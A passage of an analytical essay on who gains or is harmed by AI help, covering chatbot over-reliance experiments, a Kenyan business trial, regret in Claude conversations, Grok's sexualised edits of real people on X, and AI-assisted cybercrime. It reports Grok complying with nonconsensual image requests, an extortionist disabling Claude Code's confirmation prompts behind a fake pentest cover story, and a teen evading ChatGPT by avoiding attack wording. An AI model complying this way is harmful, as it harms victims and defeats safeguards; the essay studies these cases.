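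In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking more (a higher "need for cognition") were less likely to open the chatbot, with odds about a third lower for each standard deviation. Once they had consulted it, they were not clearly less likely to accept a wrong answer. Their odds of accepting one could have been anywhere from about a third of other people's to one and a half times as high. Fluid intelligence had a clearer effect, with the odds of following a wrong answer about three-quarters lower for each standard deviation.

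In the second experiment, neither trait predicted how often people followed the chatbot. The analysis combined right and wrong answers, so an intelligent person who accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones would show no overall difference. This makes the result less of a contradiction than it seems. People who used the chatbot at least twice also scored slightly lower on need for cognition than those who used it less, with averages of 3.36 and 3.57. This difference is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because the statistical test appears to count each of the 485 participants several times. Another analysis of the same experiment found only a weak link that could be due to chance.

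Shaw and Nave then pooled all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, and looked at puzzles where people had asked the chatbot and received a wrong answer. People one standard deviation higher in need for cognition had roughly half the odds of accepting the answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Fluid intelligence again had a somewhat larger effect. Trust in AI had the largest effect, with a one standard deviation increase multiplying the odds of accepting by about four. This is reasonable evidence that reflective people are harder to mislead, but part of the difference may be due to puzzle-solving skill, because people counted as resisting only if they also found the right answer.

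The second experiment also tested haste as a temporary state, which few studies do. Shaw and Nave randomly gave about half of the participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the pooled analysis, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points when people worked alone, by 13.5 when the chatbot was right and by 11.3 when it was wrong. The chatbot therefore helped hurried people about as much as unhurried ones and misled them slightly less. Hurried people followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people without the limit.

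However, thirty seconds leaves little time to type a question and read the reply, and Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as wrong. Someone in a hurry who gives an agent a one-line instruction has no such time limit, so the experiment may understate how much haste matters when people use agents.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. Evidently, at least some of the people who accept bad answers can spot them when they have a reason to try. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effect of being paid from the effect of learning that the chatbot makes mistakes.

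### Choosing which advice to act on

Unlike a puzzle with one right answer, business advice can help one shop and badly hurt another. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a 2023 study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They gave a random half of the owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. One coffee vendor asked how to refuse credit politely, and the owner of a small hotel wanted new ways to attract customers.

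Otis and colleagues found that the AI assistant had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But it made businesses that had been doing poorly do nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The loss is more certain than the gain, because after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, the probability of a result at least as large arising by chance was 2% for the loss and 9% for the gain.

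Dang and Nguyen, citing this experiment, noted that the difference came from which suggestions the owners carried out. Otis and colleagues give the example of an owner who can either cut prices, which the assistant might suggest to anyone, or rent out new gaming accessories, which suits that particular business.

This is some of the best evidence that careful users gain most, because it comes from real businesses rather than puzzles, but it relies on business performance as a sign of good judgement. A struggling owner may think just as hard as a successful one but have less money or a worse location, and a price cut is riskier for a business that barely makes a profit. Otis and colleagues could test this more directly, because before the trial they recorded every owner's conscientiousness, a trait that includes being organised and careful. However, the comparisons in their main correction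 for multiple tests were by past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT, and only past performance made a clear difference.

Owners also had to carry out the advice themselves, whereas an agent with access to the shop's prices could apply a discount the same evening. That would help owners who choose well but never act on their choices, and hurt those who choose badly.

### Regret in real conversations

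Neither Shaw and Nave nor Otis and colleagues asked whether people later wished they had acted differently. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such regret in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The Anthropic-led study used Claude models to read the conversations so that users' messages stayed private. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly harmless, such as routine programming, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest.

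One risk the model looked for was "action distortion", in which users hand over decisions or messages that ought to reflect their own values. A typical case is asking Claude what to write to a former partner and sending the text unchanged. When the risk was at least moderate, the model checked for evidence of resulting harm. This required that the user had taken a specific action because of the AI, and had also expressed regret or resentment or recognised that the action didn't reflect their own judgement. Plans to act didn't count, nor did regret that the user didn't attribute to the AI. When in doubt, the model had to answer "unknown".

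By these rules, users regretted an action in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. In one group of roughly 50 cases, people had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to relatives, former partners or people they were dating. Many regretted it immediately and felt the words weren't theirs. Some had damaged the relationship or been blocked.

Sharma and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. A user who sends a message and regrets it the next morning has no particular reason to return to tell the chatbot. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss regret that the user expressed in a new one.

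Regret can be rare per conversation and still fairly common per person. If somebody has three conversations a day for a year and each carries a 0.018% chance of regret, they have about an 18% chance of regretting at least one. Imagining the Digital Future (2025) surveyed 500 US chatbot users in January 2025, and 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on information from a language model. The survey asked about mistakes in general, so the similarity of the two percentages is a coincidence. The calculation assumes that everyone runs the same risk, but most of the regret may come from a small group who experience it repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which is true because they didn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

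They do provide some evidence about users' state of mind. The model rated each person's vulnerability, and about one conversation in 300 received the highest rating, which was for people whose distress had severely impaired their judgement. Among conversations with at least moderate risk, signs of actual harm became more common as vulnerability rose, but they were most strongly linked to users treating Claude as an authority or being emotionally attached to it. "Harm" here includes acquiring false beliefs as well as taking actions the user regretted.

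This fits the idea that people in a bad state are the ones who come to regret using AI. But the same model rated both distress and harm from the same text, and distressed users may be more likely than calm ones to mention regretting an equally bad decision.

### Approval at the time

People with present bias should like an exchange when it happens and regret it later. To see how users felt at the time, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of over 560,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with at least a moderate risk, and also for those in which users had adopted a false belief, presumably because the users didn't know it was false.

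Conversations in which users regretted an action got far fewer positive ratings than average. The data therefore show that people positively rated exchanges that carried a risk of regret, not exchanges they actually regretted. This is a weaker finding, because many of those users may have sent the message and been glad they did. To test present bias properly, researchers would need to ask the same person's opinion before sending the message and again a week later. People who rate conversations are also a self-selected group.

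The ratings could still matter a great deal if developers train models on them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on immediate satisfaction will produce AI that neglects people's long-term welfare. Sharma and colleagues found less cause for alarm in one of Anthropic's preference models, a program that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, collected 32 answers to each and selected those the preference model scored highest. This selection barely changed how often Claude took over the user's judgement. Such training therefore doesn't appear to teach restraint either, which is not encouraging for anyone who hopes agents will supply deliberation that their users lack.

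Developers could ask people what they want in the long run. In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish people's stated long-term preferences from immediate desires they often regret. In a nationally representative survey, they asked American users of generative AI how they would like to use it. Most valued it for practical purposes such as finishing tasks, finding information and learning, and cared less about company or emotional support.

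Such answers resemble the choice that O'Donoghue and Rabin's worker makes in February about a job in April. They may be sincere but still poorly predict what the same person asks for at midnight. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* instead covers excessive chatbot use, in a study of 334 Reddit posts and comments. The researchers linked dependence to what they call the "genie" phenomenon, in which users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. This fits the idea that friction had been restraining these users, but all of the posts came from people discussing a problem, so the study had no comparison group.

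In a second survey, Iyer and colleagues found that people who felt more able to shape a chatbot's answers also felt more in control and reported larger gains in what they could do. People who direct AI well may gain more from it, or those who gain more may feel more in control. Both the control and the gains are self-reported. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also studied how capable people feel, by closely observing 51 daily chatbot users. Feeling more capable is a poor substitute for a measured result, since Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident while the chatbot was misleading them half the time.

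Researchers can also test the AI rather than the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal, for instance in health or finance, conflicts with what they would prefer now. A model that always favored the immediate preference would be poorly suited to restraining anyone's impulses.

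### Bad advice and bad impulses

The studies support different rival answers partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What it measured | Answer it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Success at puzzles | Careful users gain most if the AI is often wrong. If it is usually right, it can supply missing judgement. |
| Otis and colleagues | Revenue and profit | Careful users gain most, if past performance reflects good judgement. |
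| Sharma and colleagues | Regret that users expressed, and ratings | None clearly. Vulnerable users seem to come off worse. |
| Iyer and colleagues | Users' own reports of aims, control and gains | Weak support for careful users gaining most. |

None of these studies counted how many extra actions impulsive people took, so none directly tests the claim that impulsive people gain most. They are mostly about people who follow bad advice, which is different from acting on impulse. Suppose one employee asks a chatbot whether to complain to their manager, gets a confident yes, sends the email and loses a promotion as a result. Another is furious after a meeting and tells an agent to send a resignation letter, which it writes and delivers perfectly. Both regret it the next day, but doubting the AI would have helped only the first employee, because the second one's mistake was acting on their own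 wish to resign.

Someone can be good at doubting a chatbot's answers but bad at doubting their own impulses. For example, a person who enjoys puzzles and distrusts chatbots may still quit a job in anger. Need for cognition might predict both accepting wrong answers and acting on impulse, but Shaw and Nave tested only whether people accepted wrong answers. Nobody in their experiments was angry or tempted by anything more than an easy solution.

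The rules in *Who's in Charge?* leave out much of the second kind. They exclude people who knowingly did something wrong with Claude's help, and people who made up their own minds and were unhappy with the result. The furious employee would count only if they connected the resignation with the AI's influence, for example by complaining that the letter had made quitting sound reasonable. The 0.018% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI helps people do things they asked for and regret.

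The two problems will probably also develop differently as AI improves. More accurate models give bad advice less often, so the advantage of users who check carefully should shrink, at least on questions with a right answer. Better agents do not reduce the number of rash requests, and they carry out more of them successfully. A trial could separate the two problems by measuring people's impulsiveness before giving them an agent, counting their requests and asking a week later which ones they regret. Otis and colleagues' baseline survey already included a personality questionnaire, so measuring impulsiveness need not be expensive.

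## Sexualised image edits with Grok on X

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to sexualise photos of other people, many of whom had not consented. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. A user could mention Grok's account under somebody's photo, type a short instruction and get the edited image back as a public reply. These edits could harm the people in the photos, whereas an employee who resigns in anger mostly harms themselves.

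*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that such abuse used to take four steps: finding a suitable program, getting a photo and uploading it, generating the image in private, and publishing it somewhere else. Grok reduced this to one request, because the photo was often already on X and Grok published its answer automatically. Dozens of apps and websites could already do the editing, but Grok removed the other work, as well as the pause between making an image and deciding to share it.

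### Counting the images

xAI introduced the editing feature in December, and use exploded on the 31st, when Musk posted Grok-made images, one of them of himself. For The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, compared the nine days before those posts with the nine days that began with them. Grok's account published 311,762 images in the first period and more than 4.4 million in the second, about 14 times as many.

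Those totals include harmless pictures. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked some by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Even if every image from the earlier nine days had been a sexualised image of a woman, the number of such images would still have risen almost sixfold.

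The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, gives a second estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and 101 of those as probably showing children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that probably show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

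With a sample that large, chance matters little for the main figure. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.7 \text{ percentage points},$$

or about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children rests on only 101 cases, so its range is wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The Center's definition of a sexualised image matters much more than the estimate's margin of error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center used an AI tool to classify the images and counted those showing anyone in underwear or swimwear. It did not look at the prompts, so the total includes pictures of invented people and of users who wanted a picture of themselves. The Guardian reports that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin did look at requests and found that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts asked for nonconsensual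 images of real women or minors, though such a small sample may not be representative.

Other counts differ widely. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites a Bloomberg report of up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one day in late December, or about 110 a minute, compared with the Center's average of 190. The detection company Copyleaks found roughly one *nonconsensual* image a minute on 31 December in the posts it observed, an estimate it called conservative, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The evidence for a huge increase in sexualised images is strong, but nobody has a reliable count of how many depicted real people without their consent.

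### Payment, blocks and other tools

In early January, X's safety account first warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January, or 9 January in some reports, X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images then fell significantly, Conger and colleagues report. On 14 January, X announced a worldwide block for all users, paying or not, on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It also stopped Grok from generating such images from scratch, but only in countries where they are illegal.

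The payment rule probably stopped casual users more than committed ones. A subscription costs the same whether someone makes one image or a hundred, so a person who wanted a single image as a joke had less reason to pay than someone who made them regularly. People who already subscribed paid nothing extra. The fee also linked requests to a payment method, which may have worried people who wanted to stay anonymous.

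After the block, Grok largely ignored the requests X had banned but still produced some similar images. Between 19 February and 27 March, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok, of which 50,041 contained a generated image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person reviewed every one. In 1,526 of the 50,041 conversations (3.05%), a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 requests from people who presented themselves as the person in the photo.

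The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared directly, because the Center counted any sexualised image, whatever the request. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and do not claim that the rate fell, but a large fall is still likely. If the rate had been only 3% in early January, at most about one in 13 of the sexualised images of women in the Times's estimate could have met the study's definition, but The Guardian's sample suggests that such requests were common. Another 1,436 conversations in the study had images that were no longer available, but even if all of them had been abusive, the share would have stayed below 6%.

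None of this covers Grok's separate app and website, where users could continue to make sexual images in private. Users could easily move there from X. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Other companies' tools also remained available, and Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes posts on X that promoted them.

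Nobody appears to have measured how many people moved from X to these alternatives, but there were many of them. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women appeared in or were associated with sexual deepfakes. They conclude that most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. Fontana and colleagues cite research in which activity on three forums for such images did not fall after the United States introduced new regulation.

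In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on Grok. In September, a Canadian child-protection group found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

### X's position and the regulators

X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk has denied knowing that Grok ever produced naked images of minors (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). The company has also tried to hold users responsible. Police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt. xAI also sued one of its users while victims were suing xAI (Masnick, 2026, *xAI,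 Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*).

By early December 2026, neither the British nor the EU investigation had produced a ruling. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and is still gathering evidence. Ofcom also found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X. X has since fixed that fault, which was not directly related to Grok. Current British law also restricts what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

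The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of its service, as EU law requires. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the beginning of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

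### Casual users, imitators and repeat users

At about the same time, editing became easier, everyone could see what others had asked for, X's owner joined in, and the platform's own tool carried out the requests. Any of these changes could have brought in new users.

The dates make it possible to roughly separate the effect of easier editing from other causes. The Center's count starts on 29 December, after the launch of one-click editing, and the Times's count starts two days later. If the two totals are comparable, Grok made at most about 110,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, and about 490,000 a day from the 31st. Editing presumably did not become much easier between those dates, so publicity, imitation and Musk's approval better explain this second rise, although it might have happened more slowly without Musk.

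The Guardian's description of users coaching one another on their requests is direct evidence of imitation. Coaching was easy because both the requests and the results were public. Musk may also have made the practice seem acceptable. Techdirt recounts that he asked Grok to edit his own face into one of these images and called the result "perfect". He had consented to that picture, but it drew attention to the fact that Grok would edit images of anyone in this way.

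In the cheating experiments, people were far more dishonest when they could give a machine a vague goal and let it work out the lie. Deniability of that kind is a less likely explanation for the Grok edits, because users typed what they wanted, often where anyone could read it. They more likely thought the request was allowed or that nobody would mind. Researchers could test how much the audience mattered by comparing public requests on X with private use of the app, which was about as easy, over the same weeks.

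Fontana and colleagues provide the only detailed figures on individual users. Of 19,998 people who asked Grok for an image, 839 made at least one confirmed abusive request. About 80% of them made exactly one. The other 170 people accounted for 56% of these requests, and the nine most active for 20%.

This looks like many casual users and a small persistent group, but the number of casual users may be partly an artefact of sampling, because the researchers saw only some of Grok's conversations. If, for illustration, they saw one in ten and every abusive user made five requests, 80% of the abusive users in the data would appear exactly once, even though none of them had made only one request. The payment rule biases the data in the opposite direction, since it had probably already driven away many people who would have tried such an edit once in January.

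The figures show that a minority did much of the harm after the restrictions, but they don't show who joined in during the surge. Nobody measured whether those users were impulsive, how long they thought before asking, or whether they regretted it. Posting such a request from one's own account suggests little thought about the consequences, unless the user expected, correctly, that there would be none.

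### Warnings about illegal searches

If many people join in because abuse seems to be allowed, telling them it isn't might stop some of them, even if the abuse is no harder to commit. The closest large test took place on the pornography site Pornhub. Since early 2021, its British users have seen a warning when they search for banned terms associated with child sexual abuse. There are more than 28,000 of these terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*. In March 2022 the site added reThink, a simple chatbot with scripted replies, which told people that child sexual abuse material is illegal and directed them to an anonymous support service.

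*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the records up to August 2023, by which time the site had displayed the chatbot about 2.8 million times. In a year of detailed data, about 2.2 million browsing sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of those triggered only one (the "desist" group). In 5,637 sessions, users kept returning to searches that triggered warnings (the "persist" group). The researchers conclude that the project had a clear deterrent effect.

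The 82% is weaker evidence than it seems. People who searched once out of curiosity might have stopped anyway, and some of the banned terms are ambiguous, so not everyone who saw the warning was looking for illegal material. The site also tracked sessions with a browser cookie, so someone who came back in private mode would count as a new session with a single warning. As with Grok's users, this means one persistent person can look like several casual ones.

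A better test is what happened when Pornhub switched the chatbot off for about a month in 2023.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, chatbot off | 0.088% |

Such searches were declining over the whole period, which could explain much of the fall between 2021 and 2022. That decline can't explain the higher share in July 2023, so the chatbot probably did deter some searches, perhaps a tenth of them. But the site had reworded the warning twice in the preceding months, which may also have made a difference. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of the warning itself, because users saw a warning in all three months and the researchers had no data from before it began.

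Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the support website and about 68 calls or chats with the helpline. Requests became rarer as the project went on. In *reThink Chatbot*, Scanlan recommends changing the warning page because its effect diminished over time. Many people who searched for a banned term as soon as they arrived stayed to watch legal videos instead. The researchers could not tell whether others went to a different site or to the dark web.

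The warning doesn't block Pornhub and takes only a moment to dismiss, so any deterrent effect comes mainly from people learning that the material is illegal and that the site has noticed. Grok gave its users the opposite impression by complying. A similar message before an edit might have put off people who were copying others, but no trial has tested one on Grok, and X's general warning in early January came too close in time to the payment rule for anyone to separate their effects.

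### From one request to a campaign

Grok needed a new request for each image, whereas an AI agent could find photos of a person, edit dozens of them, post the results on several sites and keep going after its user had calmed down. The nine most active users in Fontana and colleagues' data had about 34 confirmed cases each. Someone who lost their temper once could do that much damage by giving an agent a single instruction.

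An agent that did this through private accounts would also remove the audience. That might put off people who wanted approval, but it would make the abuse harder for victims and researchers to find. Warnings like Pornhub's would be much less effective, because the agent would do the searching and its user would never see them unless the agent refused the task or passed the message on.

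## Computer crime by people without the skills

Until recently, few people could write ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Such work used to take years of training, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which describes criminals who used the company's Claude models. The need for training kept out most people who might have liked to attack a company but didn't know how, although nobody designed it as a safeguard.

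A year of study screens people more severely than a fee or a form, because a learner can give up in any week of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an impatient learner has a 10% chance of giving up each week and a patient learner a 2% chance. The shares still learning after a year are

$$0.9^{52} \approx 0.4\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.98^{52} \approx 35\%.$$

An attack is an effort-first action, as in the earlier model, except that the effort lasts a year. If an agent cuts that year to a week, 90% of impatient people and 98% of patient people finish. The number of impatient people able to carry out an attack then grows more than 200-fold, while the number of patient people nearly triples.

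In the illustration, learning is a chore, but many hackers enjoy it. A teenager who takes programs apart every evening for fun needs little patience to get good at it. If most hackers started that way, the years of learning selected for interest in computers. An agent would then make hacking possible for people who lack that interest, and they might be no more impulsive than earlier hackers.

### Self-control and hacking

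In 1990 the criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued that low self-control is the main cause of all kinds of crime. *Juvenile Hackers* (Back, Soor and LaPrade, 2018) summarises their theory as saying that everyone is self-interested and would offend given the opportunity, but self-control holds most people back. People with little self-control are impulsive, short-sighted and fond of risk, and they prefer simple tasks. The theory has difficulty explaining hacking, which takes training that people who prefer simple tasks shouldn't get through.

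Surveys nevertheless find that young people with low self-control hack more. Back and colleagues found strong support for the theory among pupils in eight countries. But "hacking" in surveys like these can include very easy acts. *Assessing the Factors Associated With the Detection of Juvenile Hacking Behaviors* (Lee and Holt, 2020) analysed answers from 51,059 pupils in an international survey, 7.3% of whom said they had hacked. The questionnaire didn't define the word, so a pupil who had guessed a friend's password could say yes.

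Weulen Kranenbarg and Gonzalez-Garcia (2026), in *Cyber Offending Among Young People*, separated skilled offences from the rest. In late 2019 and early 2020, 725 Dutch students on IT courses, aged 12 to 25, had completed the questionnaires they used, which included a short quiz on technical knowledge. They left out password guessing and sorted the other offences into three groups. Two of these were "attack tools", which covers malware and programs that flood a website with traffic, and "misusing access", which means copying, changing or destroying data after getting in.

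| | Breaking in by technical means | Using or writing attack tools | Misusing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who did it within three months | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| IT knowledge, per quiz point | 1.27 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Low self-control, per point on the scale | No clear link | No clear link | 1.54 |
| Having a friend who offends | 2.19 | 2.71 | 2.45 |

The lower three rows are odds ratios, so 1.54 means that the odds of offending were 54% higher for each extra point.

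Knowledge was associated with breaking into computer systems, and low self-control with what people did once inside. Weulen Kranenbarg and Gonzalez-Garcia suggest that some students break in to learn how it works, perhaps with good intentions, and then find the data too tempting. If that is right, an agent that handles the break-in would expose many people to the same temptation who could not have broken in themselves.

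The middle column fits the theory less well. Running an attack tool that somebody else wrote takes little skill, and knowledge did not clearly predict these offences. Ready-made tools had therefore removed much of the skill barrier, yet impulsive students weren't clearly more likely to use them. The evidence is thin because only 76 students were in this group and some of them had written tools themselves. The students also reported their self-control and offences in the same questionnaire, so the study can't establish what caused what.

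Having a friend who offends mattered for all three groups. Friends can teach the techniques, which may explain an odd result about software piracy. *Assessing the Mediation of a Fuller Social Learning Model* (Burruss, Bossler and Holt, 2013) found that people with *lower* self-control pirated less when it controlled for what they learned from others. Low self-control affected piracy mostly through this learning. Impulsive people may tend to have friends who show them how, while among people without such help, the patient ones may be more likely to work it out alone.

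Copying software is much easier than breaking into a company, so the result may not carry over. But *Exploring the Relationship between Low Self-Control, Social Learning, and Cybercrime* describes research that found a similar pattern for hacking, where learning from others reduces the importance of self-control. In *Cybercrime, Differential Association, and Self-Control*, Dearden and Parti surveyed 1,109 US adults in 2019. They found that low self-control and contact with offenders each predicted online offending, and that the combination raised it further.

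An agent can explain an attack, as the knowledgeable friend did, and can also carry it out. If having to learn the skills had been holding back impatient people, many of the new offenders should be unskilled people who act soon after having the idea and plan very little.

### Extortion and ransomware for sale

The largest operation in Anthropic's report doesn't match that description. One criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, helped break into them and sorted the stolen files. It also used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes.

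The operator prepared for this by writing standing instructions for the agent, which set out preferred methods, a way of ranking targets and a cover story about authorised security testing. In Anthropic's simulated extract from the operation, the operator had also turned off the agent's confirmation requests. OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said a sophisticated individual can now do what once needed a team of such people. In this case the agent seems to have made up for a lack of accomplices more than a lack of training.

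A ransomware seller based in the UK comes closer to the prediction, because in this case AI replaced years of learning. Anthropic's investigators thought this person couldn't write or fix encryption software without Claude, yet the seller offered working ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package.

The seller was not in a hurry, however. The business had been running since at least January 2025, and its products became more sophisticated over time. The seller made demonstration videos of the products, advertised them on several forums and described them as for "educational and research use only". The motive was evidently money, but Anthropic lists prices and no sales or victims, so it isn't clear how well the business did.

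A third person in the report, a Russian-speaking developer, understood Windows well but relied on Claude to write the malware. Samples turned up on a public virus-scanning site within two hours of Claude producing the code. AI saves skilled people like this developer labour rather than learning, and because they can act on an idea sooner, they have less time to reconsider it.

### Teenagers with ChatGPT

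Japanese police have arrested several teenage boys over computer intrusions in which the boys used ChatGPT. They had to run the resulting programs themselves, so these cases involve a chatbot and not an agent.

In January 2025, a high-school student from Osaka took about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). Police believe he got ChatGPT to write and improve his program by avoiding any direct mention of a cyberattack. He had programmed since primary school and won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He told investigators that finding weaknesses was fun. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026) reports the arrest of a second suspect, who denies some of the allegations.

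The other well-documented suspect was 15 when police arrested him in July 2026. Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026) reports that he studied the data traffic of Bandai Channel, an animation streaming service, and found a flaw. He then had ChatGPT write a program that cancelled 46,812 accounts in under four hours. He had been learning to program since about the fourth grade. He admitted the attack and said he had no grudge against the company.

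Neither boy lacked skill, and the award-winner could probably have written his program without help. But both look like low-deliberation users. The Osaka student announced his attack on social media beforehand and reported its success live, which increased his risk of arrest. The younger boy gained nothing obvious from cancelling strangers' subscriptions. ChatGPT spared them the programming, the part of a prank most likely to take longer than the impulse behind it lasts. The news reports don't show whether either boy would have given up without it.

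An earlier case involved more planning. In February 2025, police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 over fraudulent contracts with the phone company Rakuten Mobile, as AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using AI to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) reports. According to Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT*, they bought a huge collection of stolen login details, opened phone lines with a program they had built and resold the lines for about $50,000 in cryptocurrency. They used ChatGPT to make the scheme more efficient. Although the boys were young, buying login details and finding customers for the phone lines isn't impulsive behaviour.

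Arrests are also a biased sample. In Lee and Holt's data, only a quarter of the pupils who had hacked said that anyone found out the last time they did it. A boy who announces his crime is much easier to catch than one who keeps quiet, so arrests probably make young hackers look more careless than they are. Anthropic's cases are biased the other way, because its team chooses sophisticated ones to investigate in depth.

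### Six hundred firewalls

In the strongest case from 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls* reports that Amazon's investigators concluded the attacker was one person or a small group with limited technical ability and no state support. Amazon's security chief described the attack as part of a pattern in which AI lowers the barrier to entry.

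The attacker was after money and used no newly discovered flaws. Expert Insights' *AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (2026) explains that the targets' controls could be reached from the internet and had weak passwords. The attacker had little success against better-protected systems. AI seems to have done the work of trying the same simple approach on an enormous number of devices, and probably supplied some of the knowledge needed to set it up.

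This is good evidence that AI can help unskilled people succeed, at least against weak defences. But the attack lasted more than five weeks, so it is poor evidence about impulsive people.

### Patient users

Some of the most patient users work for governments. Anthropic describes an attacker, apparently linked to the Chinese state, who used Claude for nine months against important Vietnamese organisations. The attacker was already an expert in several kinds of system and used Claude as an adviser, programmer and analyst at nearly every stage. Anthropic thinks the campaign broke into major telecommunications companies and government databases.

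North Korea's remote workers are the clearest example of people who are both unskilled and patient. The government earns money by placing them in technology jobs abroad under false identities. These workers used to need years of training at elite universities, which limited their number. The ones Anthropic found seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, and one asked how to use Outlook. Even so, they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs, and about 80% of their use of Claude looked like ordinary work for an employer.

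Holding down a job under a false name for months takes discipline, whether from the workers or from the officials who supervise them. The workers had been kept out because training was scarce and slow, not because they lacked patience. When AI removes a skill barrier, the first people to get past it may be those backed by an organisation that already wanted more staff.

In the documented cases, people who planned were more successful. The extortionist, the apparent Chinese state attacker and the North Korean workers all kept complicated operations going, and the Fortinet attacker worked steadily through a long list. The Bandai attacker succeeded only in doing a lot of damage, gained nothing from it and was arrested. Similarly, among the Kenyan business owners, those already doing well seemed to gain most from AI.

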